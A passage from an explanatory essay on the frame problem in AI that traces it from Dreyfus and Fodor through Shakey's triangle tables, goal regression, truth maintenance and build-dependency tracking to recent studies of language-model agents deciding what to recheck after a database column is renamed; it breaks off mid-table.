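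A classical AI researcher can answer that the regress stops in practice, perhaps after two or three steps. Dreyfus's side replies that it has stopped only in domains like chess, where the set of facts that could matter is known beforehand. Their view owes much to the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* describes it this way: people are immersed in a familiar world, mostly cope with it by acting, and start theorising only when that fails. On this view the problem does not arise for people, because they never begin with neutral facts that need sorting.

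That may well be a fair description of people, but it doesn't help a designer much. Dreyfus himself thought that the engineer Rodney Brooks's robots, built without a central model of the world, "finesse rather than solve" the problem, since they respond only to fixed features of their surroundings. He had more hope for models of the brain in which past experience shapes the available responses. He also held that background familiarity lets people step back and work out what is relevant, but the Encyclopedia observes that he doesn't explain how.

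### Sleeping dogs and rules of thumb

McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy contains a stopping rule. The agent stops when it has gone through the known changes, however many other beliefs it holds, and most symbolic AI programs have worked in roughly this way. The rule is sound for updating beliefs, but if the shop's agent used it to decide what to recheck, it would confirm the column's new name, which is the fact it has least reason to doubt, and then stop. R1 was following this rule when it brought out the bomb.

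McDermott also said that robots need not do better than people, who often miss consequences they had all the information to foresee, as novice chess players do. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't help an agent decide which consequences to risk missing.

Hayes's complaint that philosophers had taken over the name "frame problem" matters because it separates their problem from the one in logic. Showing that a robot doesn't know where to look doesn't refute successor state axioms. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's version the loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all. They grant that their own theory of relevance doesn't solve it and say Fodor's version shouldn't be taken too seriously, though they think the concerns behind it deserve an answer. But Hayes's complaint is only about who may use the name,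 so it doesn't help the agent decide which of the nine facts to check.

According to bounded rationality, an idea associated with the economist Herbert Simon, a reasoner with limited time and memory can't derive every consequence and shouldn't try. It should use rules of thumb and accept some mistakes. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain how to draw the boundary. An agent with time for only two checks still doesn't know which two to make.

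*Naturalizing relevance realization* makes the same objection to rules of thumb in general. To apply one, an agent has to see that its present problem resembles those the rule worked for before, and to see that, it must already have picked out the features of the situation that matter. So the rule presupposes a solution to the problem it was meant to solve. The paper adds that nobody can list every feature that might matter, so an agent can't search them systematically.

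Fodor is right that a time limit doesn't set a boundary on the consequences worth considering. I am less sure that anyone has to draw that boundary from first principles, as the circularity objection seems to require. A bad boundary leads to failures, and someone can move it after each one without a theory of relevance. Dennett considered an approach of this kind, in which a system stores stereotyped situations, called frames or scripts, that direct its attention to some features and let it take others for granted. He thought such systems did quite well while the world matched their stereotypes but failed as rigidly as insects when it didn't. His main complaint was that they didn't learn from these failures and needed a designer to patch them.

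### Language models

That complaint doesn't apply to language models in the same way, because nobody writes their stereotypes. The models learn what goes with what from an enormous amount of text. Dreyfus had said that the real problem was "knowing which facts were relevant in any given situation", not storing millions of facts. In response to this remark, Durt, Froese and Fuchs conclude in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that, in a pragmatic sense of "knowing", language models do seem to know which facts are relevant in many situations, though not all. They were writing about models of GPT-3's generation and expected later ones to improve.

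Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, look in Dreyfus's writing on chess for a way a computer could get round his argument. Dreyfus saw three ways for a machine to play well. It could count out every continuation, which is hopeless because there are at least 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. It could use a shortcut like the one for nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from any one row and whoever takes the last match wins. The machine writes the size of each row in binary and combines them with exclusive-or, which puts a 1 wherever an odd number of the rows have a 1. A player who always leaves a result of zero will win without considering any replies. For example, rows of 3, 4 and 5 give 2, and taking two matches from the first row leaves 1, 4 and 5, which gives zero. Chess has no known shortcut like this. The third way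 was to use explicit rules of thumb for ignoring pointless moves, but Dreyfus thought that experts' skill couldn't be put into such rules.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also used a method that Dreyfus hadn't thought of. It stored 700,000 games played by grandmasters. When a position had come up before, it favoured moves that strong players had often chosen and that had led to wins, and sometimes it played such a move without any search. Martin and Williams describe this as using human intelligence without first turning it into general rules, and they see an affinity with generative AI. An agent could decide where to stop checking in the same way. People have written a great deal about what breaks when someone renames a column, and a model trained on that writing can learn from it where to look. Deep Blue had to go back to calculating when a position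 was new, and the agent would have the same weakness when a change was unfamiliar.

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives an account of how the selection works inside a model. A language model predicts text one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and training determines which earlier tokens count towards each prediction. In a sentence saying that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund", both "dog" and "German" are relevant to predicting "Hund". The model learns this from examples rather than axioms, so it avoids Minsky's objection. But a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, still computes a weight for every earlier token in its input, so it doesn't quite ignore the irrelevant ones as Dennett asked. In a sense it is R2D1 with enough computing power to finish the list. It also learns which words matter to the next word, which helps an agent only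 so far as the predicted text correctly describes what the action has done.

Critics in Dreyfus's tradition say that the problem has only been hidden. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem he identified, but argues that they do so by calculating distances in a mathematical space, with nothing at stake for them. On this view, they can handle uncertainty, which is a matter of probabilities, but not ambiguity, which requires judging what matters. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) similarly attributes models' false statements to a design that simulates relations in language without grounding in a world.

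I don't think it matters whether a model cares about the shop if it checks the right things. The distinction between uncertainty and ambiguity is harder to dismiss. If the owner asked the agent to tidy the column names and didn't say whether a day without the orders report would be acceptable, the agent can't decide from probabilities alone whether the report is worth checking.

Durt and colleagues attribute the models' success to patterns in human language use, not to understanding. They add that the limits of written language make it easier for a model to be convincing, because readers fill in the missing context. This raises a more practical worry about models that act. A person who reads a model's advice about renaming a column will fill in what it leaves out about this particular shop. When the model acts on its own advice, nobody supplies that context, and the signup form may break.

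An agent built on a language model usually keeps stored sentences, because its plan, its notes and the results of its earlier checks are all text in its input. A line saying that the signup form works will stay there after the renaming, like any entry in a classical robot's database, until something prompts the model to doubt it. Such an agent can therefore face the frame problem, even though there is an argument that neural networks avoid it. Much of the problem's philosophical weight comes from the assumption that thinking consists of inference over stored sentences, and a network's weights are not sentences. Some philosophers had argued well before language models that networks face the problem anyway.

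*Realize What Matters* (2026) draws on a cognitive science theory that people discover what is relevant through continued interaction with their surroundings, guided by their goals. The paper uses the idea to organise large amounts of text for a model's reasoning, but it also suits an agent that can inspect its surroundings. If the agent opens the signup form and finds an error about a missing column, it should look for other things that read that column. If the form and the customer list both work, it has some reason to stop. Nobody has to set the stopping point in advance, because it depends partly on what the checks find, but the agent still needs a sensible place to begin.

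*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that many such disputes can't be settled by considering the general characteristics of untrained models and require experiments on trained ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) makes a start by turning the frame problem into a natural-language prompt. Such a prompt can test whether a model picks out the facts that matter from a description, but in the shop nobody has written that description. Even if a model has learned that signup forms usually read the customers table, it still has to open the shop's form to check whether that form does.

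## Which facts does the rest of the plan depend on?

The shop's agent can use its own plan to decide where to start looking. Suppose the owner asked for the column to be named "email_address" and for the signup form to work. The agent has issued the command to rename the column, and the only step left is to update the form to use the new name. That step can succeed only if certain facts are true now. The oldest working method of choosing what to recheck is to check only those facts. It belongs to *execution monitoring*, in which an agent compares the world with what its plan requires while carrying the plan out, and repairs or replaces the plan when the two don't match.

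### Shakey's triangle tables

SRI's robot Shakey worked this way in the early 1970s. STRIPS made its plans, and a second program, PLANEX, carried them out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described a first version that executed only the part of a plan still necessary for the task. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) gave more detail in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. They noted that many problems would disappear if the robot made a new plan after every step, but they judged that this would take too much computation. Instead, they wanted PLANEX to skip steps that had become unnecessary, and to notice when a step had failed and repeat it.

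PLANEX uses information saved during planning. To put a step in a plan, STRIPS must prove that the step's preconditions will hold when the robot reaches it, and it saves the facts used in the proof. A *triangle table* arranges these facts by the step that needs them and the step that supplies them. In one of the paper's examples, the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan is to go through the door into room 2 and push the box back through the same door.

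| | True from the start | Supplied by going through the door | Supplied by pushing the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to go through the door | The robot is in room 1; the door joins rooms 1 and 2 | | |
| Needed to push the box | The box is in room 2; the door joins rooms 1 and 2; doors lead both ways | The robot is in room 2 | |
| Needed for the goal | The object is a box | | The box is in room 1 |

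The filled cells form a triangle because a step can supply facts only to what comes after it. The facts that must be true before a given step are in that step's row and the rows below it, in the columns to the left of the one for the step's own effects. Fikes and colleagues call this block a *kernel*. The kernel for pushing the box contains five facts. It excludes the box being in room 1, because the push will bring that about, and the robot being in room 1, because the step that needed it is over.

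After every action, PLANEX starts at the bottom of the table. If the facts in the goal's kernel all hold, it stops. Otherwise, it tries the kernel of the last step, then the one before, until it finds a kernel that holds, and executes that step. If no kernel holds, STRIPS makes a new plan. When nothing unexpected happens, PLANEX executes the steps in order. If the push fails and leaves the box in room 2 with the robot, the kernel for pushing still holds and PLANEX pushes again. If somebody else has moved the box to room 1, PLANEX stops at once.

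The kernels can also be general. Before storing a plan, the system replaces names such as "box 1" with variables wherever the plan would still work. In the paper's example, a robot means to push a box under a window and finds another box already there. PLANEX would carry on with that box, because the plan can use any box under the window.

A typical state of Shakey's surroundings (seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes) took about 160 axioms to describe, so a kernel of five facts leaves far less to check. But PLANEX tests a kernel against the robot's stored model, so the test depends on the observations that keep the model up to date. Without them, the add and delete lists alone would make the model agree with the plan, and every test would pass. A kernel is therefore more useful as a list of what the robot should observe.

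Pushing the box also brings the robot back to room 1. Nothing in the plan depends on this, so PLANEX never tests it. Fikes and colleagues wanted their tables to identify each step's "important effects (as opposed to side effects)", meaning those important to the plan. Nilsson later judged the reasons for the tables still relevant and proposed building a robot programming language on them (*Triangle Tables*, 1985).

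### Working backwards from the goal

Several later systems also attached conditions to the steps of a plan. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, pointed out that they were all computing the same thing, which is *goal regression*. The regression of a condition through an action is whatever must hold before the action for the condition to hold after it. Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011), in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, give a simple version for actions with add and delete lists. If ψ is the set of facts that must hold after action *a*, then the set that must hold before it is:

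R(ψ, *a*) = (ψ − Add(*a*)) ∪ Pre(*a*)

The facts that must hold before the action are those in ψ, minus the facts the action supplies, plus the facts it needs. If the action deletes any fact in ψ, no starting state will make ψ hold afterward.

For the shop, the agent might describe its two steps as follows:

- Renaming the column needs the column's name to be "email". It deletes that fact and adds that the name is "email_address".
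- Updating the form needs the column's name to be "email_address" and the web server to be running. It adds that the signup form works.

The agent then works backwards:

1. The goal is that the name is "email_address" and the form works.
2. Updating the form supplies "the form works", so that fact drops out, and the step's two needs go in. Before the update, the name must be "email_address" and the web server must be running.
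3. Renaming supplies the new name, so that drops out and the old name goes in. Before the renaming, the name must be "email" and the web server must be running.

The agent has supposedly renamed the column, so it is at line 2 and has two of its ten facts to check. One is the column's name, which Scherl and Levesque's agent would never read back. Suppose another program had locked the table and the renaming failed without an error message. The form still works, because the column it reads still has its old name. If the agent carries on, it will break the form by pointing it at a column that doesn't exist. If it reads the name first, it will find that line 2 is false and line 3 is true, and it will repeat the renaming.

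Whether the form works is not on the list at line 2, even though a successful renaming has probably broken it. The agent is about to repair the form anyway, so checking it now couldn't change what the agent does next. After the update, the goal is the only condition left, and the form is on the list. Whether a fact is worth checking can therefore change as the plan proceeds.

Fritz and McIlraith prove that a monitor using these conditions executes a step exactly when the plan from that step on will still reach the goal, and that it always picks the latest such step. The proof assumes that the action descriptions are right and that something supplies an estimate of the current state, though the estimate can be incomplete. They suggest that an agent with limited sensing can use the conditions to decide what to sense and what to ignore. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*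 addresses whether even a relevant fact is worth checking, by weighing the burden of monitoring against the value of what it reveals.

### Interference, better plans and flexible orders

A plan may be a program with loops and choices instead of a fixed list of steps. In *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski (1998) consider a robot that builds a tower of lettered blocks spelling "Rome" or "Paris" while a sometimes malicious agent moves blocks behind its back. After each action, the monitor checks whether an outside event has occurred and whether it can affect the program's success. If it can, the robot plans a way to put things back as they would have been without the event, then resumes its program. Otherwise it carries on. Fritz and McIlraith point out that this monitor simulates the rest of the program forwards each time it finds a discrepancy,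 instead of using regression, which does the work once, beforehand.

De Giacomo and colleagues assume that every discrepancy comes from an outside event and that the robot observes all such events. When a questioner objected that observations would sometimes be faulty, they agreed. The first assumption matters more for the frame problem, because it rules out an agent whose own actions have effects missing from its axioms. The paper offers a workaround in which a robot that senses only facts invents an outside event for each fact that differs from its model. If the shop's agent broke a form by renaming a column, it could attribute the damage to an outside event and repair the form, but it would learn nothing about renaming columns.

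Sometimes a plan will still reach the goal but is no longer the best one. Fritz and McIlraith mainly study how to notice this. In their example, an agent has to buy goods at one of two markets and bring them to a depot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trip to market 1 costs 4 and goods there cost 3 each, while the trip to market 2 costs 10 and goods there cost 2 each. Five items cost 19 in total at market 1 and 20 at market 2, so the agent sets off for market 1. If the order then rises to eight items, the totals become 28 and 26, and the agent should turn round. Their monitor therefore also regresses the cost of each alternative that the planner considered. The agent should recheck the price at market 2, although its plan never goes there, but not the price at a market the planner never considered.

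They tested the method on 2,574 artificial disturbances in a planning problem of this type. On average, a disturbance affected only 1.18% of the preconditions that a planner starting afresh would have evaluated, and the monitor was about 209 times faster than replanning. In 545 cases, the disturbance affected nothing relevant to the plan or its alternatives. The monitor's check is conservative, and in 684 cases it could not confirm that a working plan was still the best, although replanning showed that it was in 340 of them. These results measure how quickly the monitor can judge a change it has been told about, and don't include the work of finding the change.

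Muise and colleagues deal with plans that leave the order of some steps open. Suppose the owner also wants the customer list to work, and updating it requires a password. The agent plans to update the form first and then the list. Regression shows that it needs the new column name, the web server and a valid password before it starts. Now a coworker repairs the list, and then the password expires. A monitor that follows the fixed order finds no condition that holds, so the agent replans, even though only the form still needs work and the agent has everything it needs to update it. A monitor that considers both orders finds another sufficient set of conditions (the new name, the web server and a working list), so the agent updates the form.

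Two steps that can be done in either order give three such sets, not counting the goal itself, and *k* independent steps give 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1. Muise and colleagues found this unwieldy above about 15 steps, which give 32,767 sets. On standard planning problems, their method could continue in up to 2.5 times as many states as a fixed-order monitor, though that count includes states that would never occur in practice. A missing fact therefore isn't always a reason to stop. For example, an agent that finds its password invalid may do better to look at the customer list before it makes a new plan.

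### Stating the check before acting

All these methods need formal descriptions of actions, and nobody writes those for a web browser or a command line. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, have a language model write the conditions in ordinary sentences. The agent begins with a chain of statements, each describing how the world should look at one stage, with the goal as the last. It then repeats a short loop:

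1. Choose an action meant to make the next statement true.
2. Take the action and compare the result with the statement.
3. If they match, record the statement as certified and move on. One result may certify several statements at once.
4. If they don't match, try a different action for the same statement. After a fixed number of failures, rewrite the rest of the chain.

For the shop, the chain might be "the customers table has a column called email_address", followed by "a test signup saves an address". Writing the statement first keeps the agent from looking at the result and then deciding it was what it wanted. Much as in PLANEX, the agent retries a failed step and makes a new plan only after repeated failures. The important difference is that the model writes its statements from general knowledge instead of deriving them by regression, so they may omit something the later steps need.

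Jeong and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks against published systems that, like theirs, involve no extra training:

| Benchmark | Task | Measure | State-Centric Decision Process | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Plan a trip under constraints | Plans passing all checks | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| AssistantBench | Research questions on the web | Accuracy | 31.8% | 28.3% |
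| ScienceWorld | Do experiments in a simulator | Average score | 59.2 | 47.9 |
| HotpotQA | Answer by combining documents | Exact match | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| MuSiQue | The same, with longer chains | Exact match | 41.4% | 34.2% |

The method's advantage in ScienceWorld was larger on long tasks, where it scored 50.4 and the best rival scored 34.8. The compared methods don't always use the same model, because the rivals use the models from their original papers. For instance, the best rival on MuSiQue used GPT-3.

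Of the five benchmarks, only ScienceWorld tests checking after acting, because its agent changes its surroundings, for example by heating water or moving objects. On the other four, the agent assembles an answer from information that doesn't change. In TravelPlanner, the program removes every option that would break a constraint before the model chooses, so any choice will pass. This filtering, rather than checking, may explain much of the gain there.

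Jeong and colleagues also estimated how the agent would score if it accepted every result without comparing it with the statement. The ScienceWorld score fell from 59.2 to 15.7, and one of the two MuSiQue scores fell from 51.9 to 10.1, because an unsupported finding corrupts the steps that rely on it. They estimated these scores by rescaling those of recorded runs, so they are weaker evidence than new runs without the check would be.

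The checker makes mistakes too, so a certified statement is only a belief with better support than most. Except in TravelPlanner, a language model does most of the judging, and its verdict that the agent had reached the goal matched a correct answer 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue. In ScienceWorld, inaccurate checking was the main cause of failure. The agent can also get credit there for knowing where an object is just by entering a room it hasn't visited, because the stricter check was impossible to pass when objects were hidden in closed containers.

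### What the plan leaves out

Suppose the shop's agent has followed regression to the end. It renamed the column, read the name back, confirmed that the server was running, updated the form and made a test signup. Every fact in the goal holds, so it stops. But the nightly export also selects the column by its old name, so it fails that night, and the newsletter script finds no new file to read. The agent never checked the export or the script. Regression could not have put them on its list, because neither is part of the goal or required by any step.

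Fritz and McIlraith's proof doesn't help, because it is about reaching the goal and the agent did reach it. The omission was harmless for Shakey, since the effects its plan didn't need were usually things like the robot being in a different room. But in a business, other people and programs rely on things that play no part in the agent's task.

The owner could add "the export works" to the goal. Updating the form doesn't make this true, so regression carries it back unchanged, and the agent must check the export before it updates the form. It finds the export broken, so no condition holds, and it makes a new plan. This works even though the agent's description of renaming doesn't include the damage. (If it did, regression would fail at that step, and the agent would know before acting that the plan would fail.) But somebody has to think of the export first. The owner could instead add everything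 the shop wants to keep, but the remaining steps make very little of it true, so the agent would have to check almost all of it at every stage.

Jeong and colleagues' agent can miss the same kind of fact, because its chain of statements leads only to the goal. A model might well write a statement about exports, but the loop doesn't require it to.

The agent may still discover the damage later. If its task next week is to send a newsletter, regression will put the export's file on the list and the agent will find the fault, but by then no newsletters will have gone out for a week. To find the fault the same day, the agent would have to start from the column it changed and check what else reads that column.

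## How do dependency records narrow down what to recheck?

To start from the column, the shop's agent needs to know what relies on it. Suppose it has kept dependency records while working in the shop, and four of them matter here:

- The signup form reads the column.
- The customer list reads the column.
- The nightly export reads the column.
- The newsletter script reads the export's file.

The agent can then work out where to look:

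1. Put the changed fact on a list.
2. Take a fact from the list and find every record in which something relies on it.
3. Add those things to the list, unless they are already there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fact on the list has had its turn.
5. Recheck everything on the list except the fact it started with.

After the renaming, the list starts with the column. Three records lead from it to the form, the customer list and the export. Nothing relies on the form or the customer list, but the newsletter script relies on the export, so the script goes on the list too. Nothing relies on the script, so the search ends. It has *reached* four of the nine facts, and the agent doesn't recheck the orders report, the backups, the web server, the disk space or the invoice numbering. Following records from one dependent to the next is called *transitive* propagation. Without it, the agent would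 never reach the newsletter script, which doesn't use the customers table directly.

The search only runs from a thing to whatever relies on it. The form also relies on the web server, but a renamed column can't harm the server through the form, so the server stays off the list. At the same point in the plan, the list from regression was the column's new name and the web server. The two lists don't overlap because regression finds what the remaining steps need, while the records find what the renaming may have disturbed.

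The amount of checking depends on how many things rely on the column, regardless of how many other facts the business has. But a missing record can make the agent miss facts. If the record linking the export to the column is missing, the agent finds the form and the customer list but misses the export. It also misses the script, because the search can reach the script only through the export. If instead the record linking the script to the export were missing, the agent would miss only the script. The agent gets no warning in either case, because the search ends the same way whether or not the records are complete.

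### Beliefs and their reasons

AI researchers used such records early on to manage a program's beliefs. STRIPS stored each derived statement with the primitive statements it was derived from. In the late 1970s, Jon Doyle at MIT turned the idea into a general component for reasoning programs, the *truth maintenance system*. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (1977) described it as a new way of representing knowledge about beliefs, and a longer account followed in 1979.

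According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of work on belief change, the system has a node for each belief and marks it IN if the program currently accepts it and OUT if it doesn't. *Justifications* connect the nodes, each giving a combination of beliefs that supports another. Suppose the agent believes that the next newsletter will go out, and the justification is that the export and the script both work. If "the export works" goes OUT, that justification fails and the system looks for another. If the owner has promised to send the newsletter by hand should anything go wrong, the belief that it will go out stays IN. Otherwise that belief goes OUT, and the system checks whatever the agent had concluded from it.

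Doyle's records are non-monotonic, so a justification can also require that some belief be OUT. The persistence assumption can therefore be written directly, by making "the form works" IN as long as "something has broken the form" is OUT. The records can also be used backwards. When two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces their justifications to the underlying assumptions and picks some to give up. If a customer reports that the form has failed, the agent can trace "the form works" back to the assumption that the column is called "email" and identify a possible cause. An agent with a successor state axiom that omits renaming would have ruled out that cause.

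According to *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), a paper on cleaning up knowledge stored by language models, research on truth maintenance and later on databases settled how to propagate a retraction if the recorded justifications are correct. They usually are correct when the program made the derivations itself, as in STRIPS. The shop's agent didn't write the nightly export, so it has to find out some other way what the export was derived from.

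### Make and its missing lines

Programmers who edit one file of a large program must likewise decide which other files to recompile. Feldman (1978) observed in *Make* that changing a declaration can put a dozen other files out of date. Forgetting to recompile one of them causes a bug that is hard to track down, and recompiling everything "just to be safe is very wasteful". Programmers still use his tool, Make, which reads a description file where they list what depends on what.

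In Feldman's example, a program called prog is built from three source files, x.c, y.c and z.c. A compiler turns each into an object file, and a further step combines the object files into prog. The files x.c and y.c both include declarations from a file named defs, but z.c doesn't. Suppose someone edits defs and then runs Make to rebuild prog. Make works down from prog to the object files and then to the files they depend on, comparing when each was last modified. Because the object files for x.c and y.c are now older than defs, Make recompiles both source files without checking whether the edit affected them. It leaves z.c alone and combines the object files into prog again.

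Make begins with the result somebody wants, so it does nothing to prog if nobody asks for it, whereas truth maintenance begins with what changed. Research on incremental computation, which reuses earlier results when only some of the inputs change, has combined the two directions. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Adapton, a system that marks the dependents of a change as "dirty" and updates them only when someone demands a result. The shop's agent could do the same, marking all four facts as doubtful right after the renaming and testing the newsletter script on the day the next newsletter is due. That is better than finding the fault by accident a week later, since the agent can at least warn the owner. But it suits only facts that nobody else relies on in the meantime, because a colleague who opens the export's file tonight won't see the agent's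 marks.

*Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) describes two kinds of error in the dependency records that Make uses to build software. A *missing dependency* is a real dependency that the description file omits, so Make leaves an out-of-date file unchanged. A *redundant dependency* is listed in the file but doesn't exist, so Make does unnecessary work. Missing dependencies are more serious. Coetzee (2012), in *A model and framework for reliable build systems*, notes that a single omission is enough to make an incremental build reuse stale results, while a build that runs every step in order can still produce correct ones. So a programmer may not notice the omission until someone runs an incremental build.

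Missing dependencies are also common. *LaForge* (2021), a paper introducing a build tool, cites a study that found serious errors in the build specifications of more than two-thirds of the open-source programs it analysed. Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt (2020), in *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies*, say that most build scripts both omit necessary dependencies and include unnecessary ones. Instead of relying on people to list dependencies, their system records which files each command uses as it runs, so the records are correct by construction.

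### Records from what an agent has read

An agent that works through tools can copy this remedy, because its tool calls leave a log of everything it read before each decision. Several 2026 experiments test records made in this or a similar way. In all of them, the experimenters revise a value or a user mentions some news, so the agent learns what has changed. The experiments don't test changes caused by the agent's own actions. An agent that has just acted knows only what it meant to change, so if the action had other effects, its search for what to recheck will start from an incomplete list.

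*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) reports on 120 simulated office workflows in procurement, scheduling and resource allocation. In a procurement workflow, an agent chooses a supplier under a written policy, and the spending, approval and reminders depend on that choice. The agent first sees the policies and a directory of the available records, without their values. It then requests records and makes a plan of about 15 decisions on average. A language model reviews the policies, the plan and the records the agent read, and lists the fields each decision depends on. These dependencies form the *extracted graph*.

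Four updates follow, one of them irrelevant on purpose. After each one, the program searches the graph for the decisions that the update reaches, gives the model the facts recorded as supporting them, and has it make those decisions again. The other decisions stand. A plan counts as correct only if every decision in it is right. Retinraj ran each workflow twice with each of two models, gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-6-luna, which costs a twentieth as much, and compared five methods:

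| Method | Correct plans, Sol | Correct plans, Luna | Decisions reviewed per update, Sol | Cost per workflow, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redo every decision from all current facts | 100% | 99.4% | 14.67 | 2.73 cents |
| Redo every decision from a running summary | 99.6% | 61.1% | 14.67 | 4.71 cents |
| Review whatever shares keywords with the update | 24.3% | 24.8% | 8.00 | 2.13 cents |
| Extracted graph | 73.3% | 87.6% | 5.43 | 2.45 cents |
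| Verified graph | 100% | 98.0% | 6.08 | 1.54 cents |

The *verified graph* contains the true dependencies, which Retinraj took from the program that generated the workflows. With it, Sol reviewed about 40% of the decisions and made no mistakes, so following records works when the records are right. However, a real agent would have to do extra work to obtain such a graph, and the results don't include that work.

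Retinraj also deliberately damaged the extracted graphs in 30 of the workflows. Dropping about 30% of the records brought both models down to 0% correct plans. That is less surprising than it looks, because if ten records all matter to a plan, a random 30% cut has about a 3% chance of sparing them all, and a mistake at one update stays in the plan at the next. Following only direct records gave 9.2% correct plans, because the agent would reconsider the supplier but not the spending, the approval or the reminders. In the shop, the same shortcut would miss the newsletter script. For agents as for Make, missing records cause errors, while extra ones waste effort. Adding false records raised the number of decisions that Sol reviewed from 5.42 to 9.08 without making its plans any worse.

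The extracted graphs had almost no false records, but Sol's contained only 82.4% of the true ones, against 94.9% for Luna's. The difference comes from what the agents read. An agent can correctly choose supplier A after seeing that A qualifies, without opening the records of suppliers B and C. If A later becomes ineligible, the graph has no records of the alternatives. Sol read 92.6% of the relevant records and Luna 99.9%, so the more expensive model seems to have done worse here partly because it read less.

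In one test, Retinraj kept the same selection of decisions but gave the model all the current facts when it remade them. Sol went from 70.8% to 100% on the 30 workflows, so its graph had picked out the right decisions to review, but the model had lacked the facts to remake them. Luna hardly improved, from 88.3% to 89.2%, which suggests that its graphs were leaving out decisions that needed review. Retinraj found one omission that would have that effect in resource allocation, where a graph could lack the link between an allocation and the decision about which service came first, so the allocation stayed the same after the order reversed.

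Tracing avoids this problem with build commands because the system can rerun the command and record whatever it reads the second time. Retinraj's agent could not open more records during a repair. An agent that could might look up B and C when A fails, but the study leaves open how much that would help. Rereading also helps only with decisions that the search has reached. If the shop has a script that reads the column only on the last day of the month, a log from any other day won't show the connection, so a search that starts from the renamed column won't find the script.

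As a simple improvement, Retinraj then showed the model that builds the graph the complete directory of records and fields, still without the values of those the agent hadn't read. The model can then note that B and C exist and might matter. On 60 new workflows from the same generator, Sol's plans were all correct. Luna's were correct 84.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% when it redid everything. Even with no failures in 60 workflows, Sol's true failure rate could still be nearly 5%.

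With the improved graph, Sol reviewed well under half of the decisions at each update, but the total cost fell by only 4.0% because it included making the first plan and building the graph. The original extracted graph saved 10.2%, but about a quarter of the plans were wrong. More updates would spread out the cost of building the graph, though Retinraj tried only four. The prompt also supplied the facts in this study. Avoiding a recheck would presumably save more when it requires running an export or making a test signup.

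Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had two models keep sets of linked project documents consistent as the sources changed. One model, DeepSeek Flash, extracted the dependency records that both used and recovered 414 of 426. All 12 missing records came from one of the six workspaces, where the model left out the same four on each of three attempts. Because of those omissions, the first round of edits couldn't reach two out-of-date items. When a separate checker reported the items that still failed, the agent could search more widely, and the other model, GLM-5.3-Flash, repaired everything.

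Narrowing the scope had a benefit that Retinraj's study doesn't show. DeepSeek Flash finished with all items correct in 9 of 18 runs when it could edit everything and review its own work, and in 15 when it could edit only what the records reached. With more to edit, it had more chances to spoil something that was already right. GLM-5.3-Flash made no such mistakes, so narrowing the scope didn't help it, and missing records lowered its result from 18 of 18 to 15. Including the tokens used to build the records, DeepSeek Flash used slightly more tokens with the narrower scope than when it could edit everything.

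### Asking whether the record is real

Many dependencies never appear in a log, because the agent picked them up from conversation. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an example. An assistant remembers that its user is free on Friday afternoon and that a 3pm review is therefore feasible. Just before it schedules the review, the user mentions a flight that afternoon. This directly contradicts only the first memory, so an assistant that corrects only that memory will still book the review.

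The StateGraph system first proposes pairs of memories that may be connected, using clues such as a shared task, a shared period of time or words like "because" and "so we can". For each pair, it then asks a language model whether the second memory would still hold if the first were no longer true and all the other evidence stayed the same. StateGraph uses the answer to grade the connection. It is *strict* if the second memory fails without the first. It is *weak* if the first memory contributes to the second but losing it leaves the second undecided, or if other evidence is enough to support the second. If the second memory is unaffected, the two are merely related and StateGraph doesn't record a dependency.

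For the shop, the question is whether the export would still work if the column were no longer called "email". The export selects the column by that name, so it would break, and the record is strict. The orders report doesn't use customers' email addresses, so it has no record, even if it mentions customers on every page. If the agent knows that the customer list shows email addresses but has never seen how it fetches them, it can't tell whether the list would still work, so the record is weak.

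When a fact changes, StateGraph follows the records and checks each memory it reaches for *alternative support*, meaning current evidence that is enough by itself and doesn't depend on what has just failed. A memory with such support stays current. If a memory has none and the record leading to it is strict, StateGraph marks the memory as stale and continues from there. If the record is weak, StateGraph marks the memory only as "uncertain" and searches no further along that record. For example, if a customer has signed up since the renaming, the agent has fresh evidence that the form works. A signup from the week before the renaming wouldn't count, because it succeeded under the old name. StateGraph is applying Doyle's rule about other justifications, with a language model judging what counts as one.

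StateGraph marks memories but doesn't recheck them, so an agent would have to add that step itself. The memories marked uncertain seem the natural ones to recheck, since reasoning has failed to settle them.

Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases. In one, a courier has printed a label for a parcel to 12 Elm Street, someone has estimated from the label's route that it will arrive on Thursday, and an email telling Lena so is waiting to go out. Then the user asks for the parcel to go to 88 Oak Avenue. The label, the estimate and the email lie one, two and three steps away from the address. StateGraph marked all three as stale and kept an unrelated note about a gift message. In 40 of the cases, something depends on the changed fact, and the main score rates how well a system identifies the memories that have lost their support. It runs to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms:

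| System | One step (15 cases) | Two steps (15 cases) | Three or more (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
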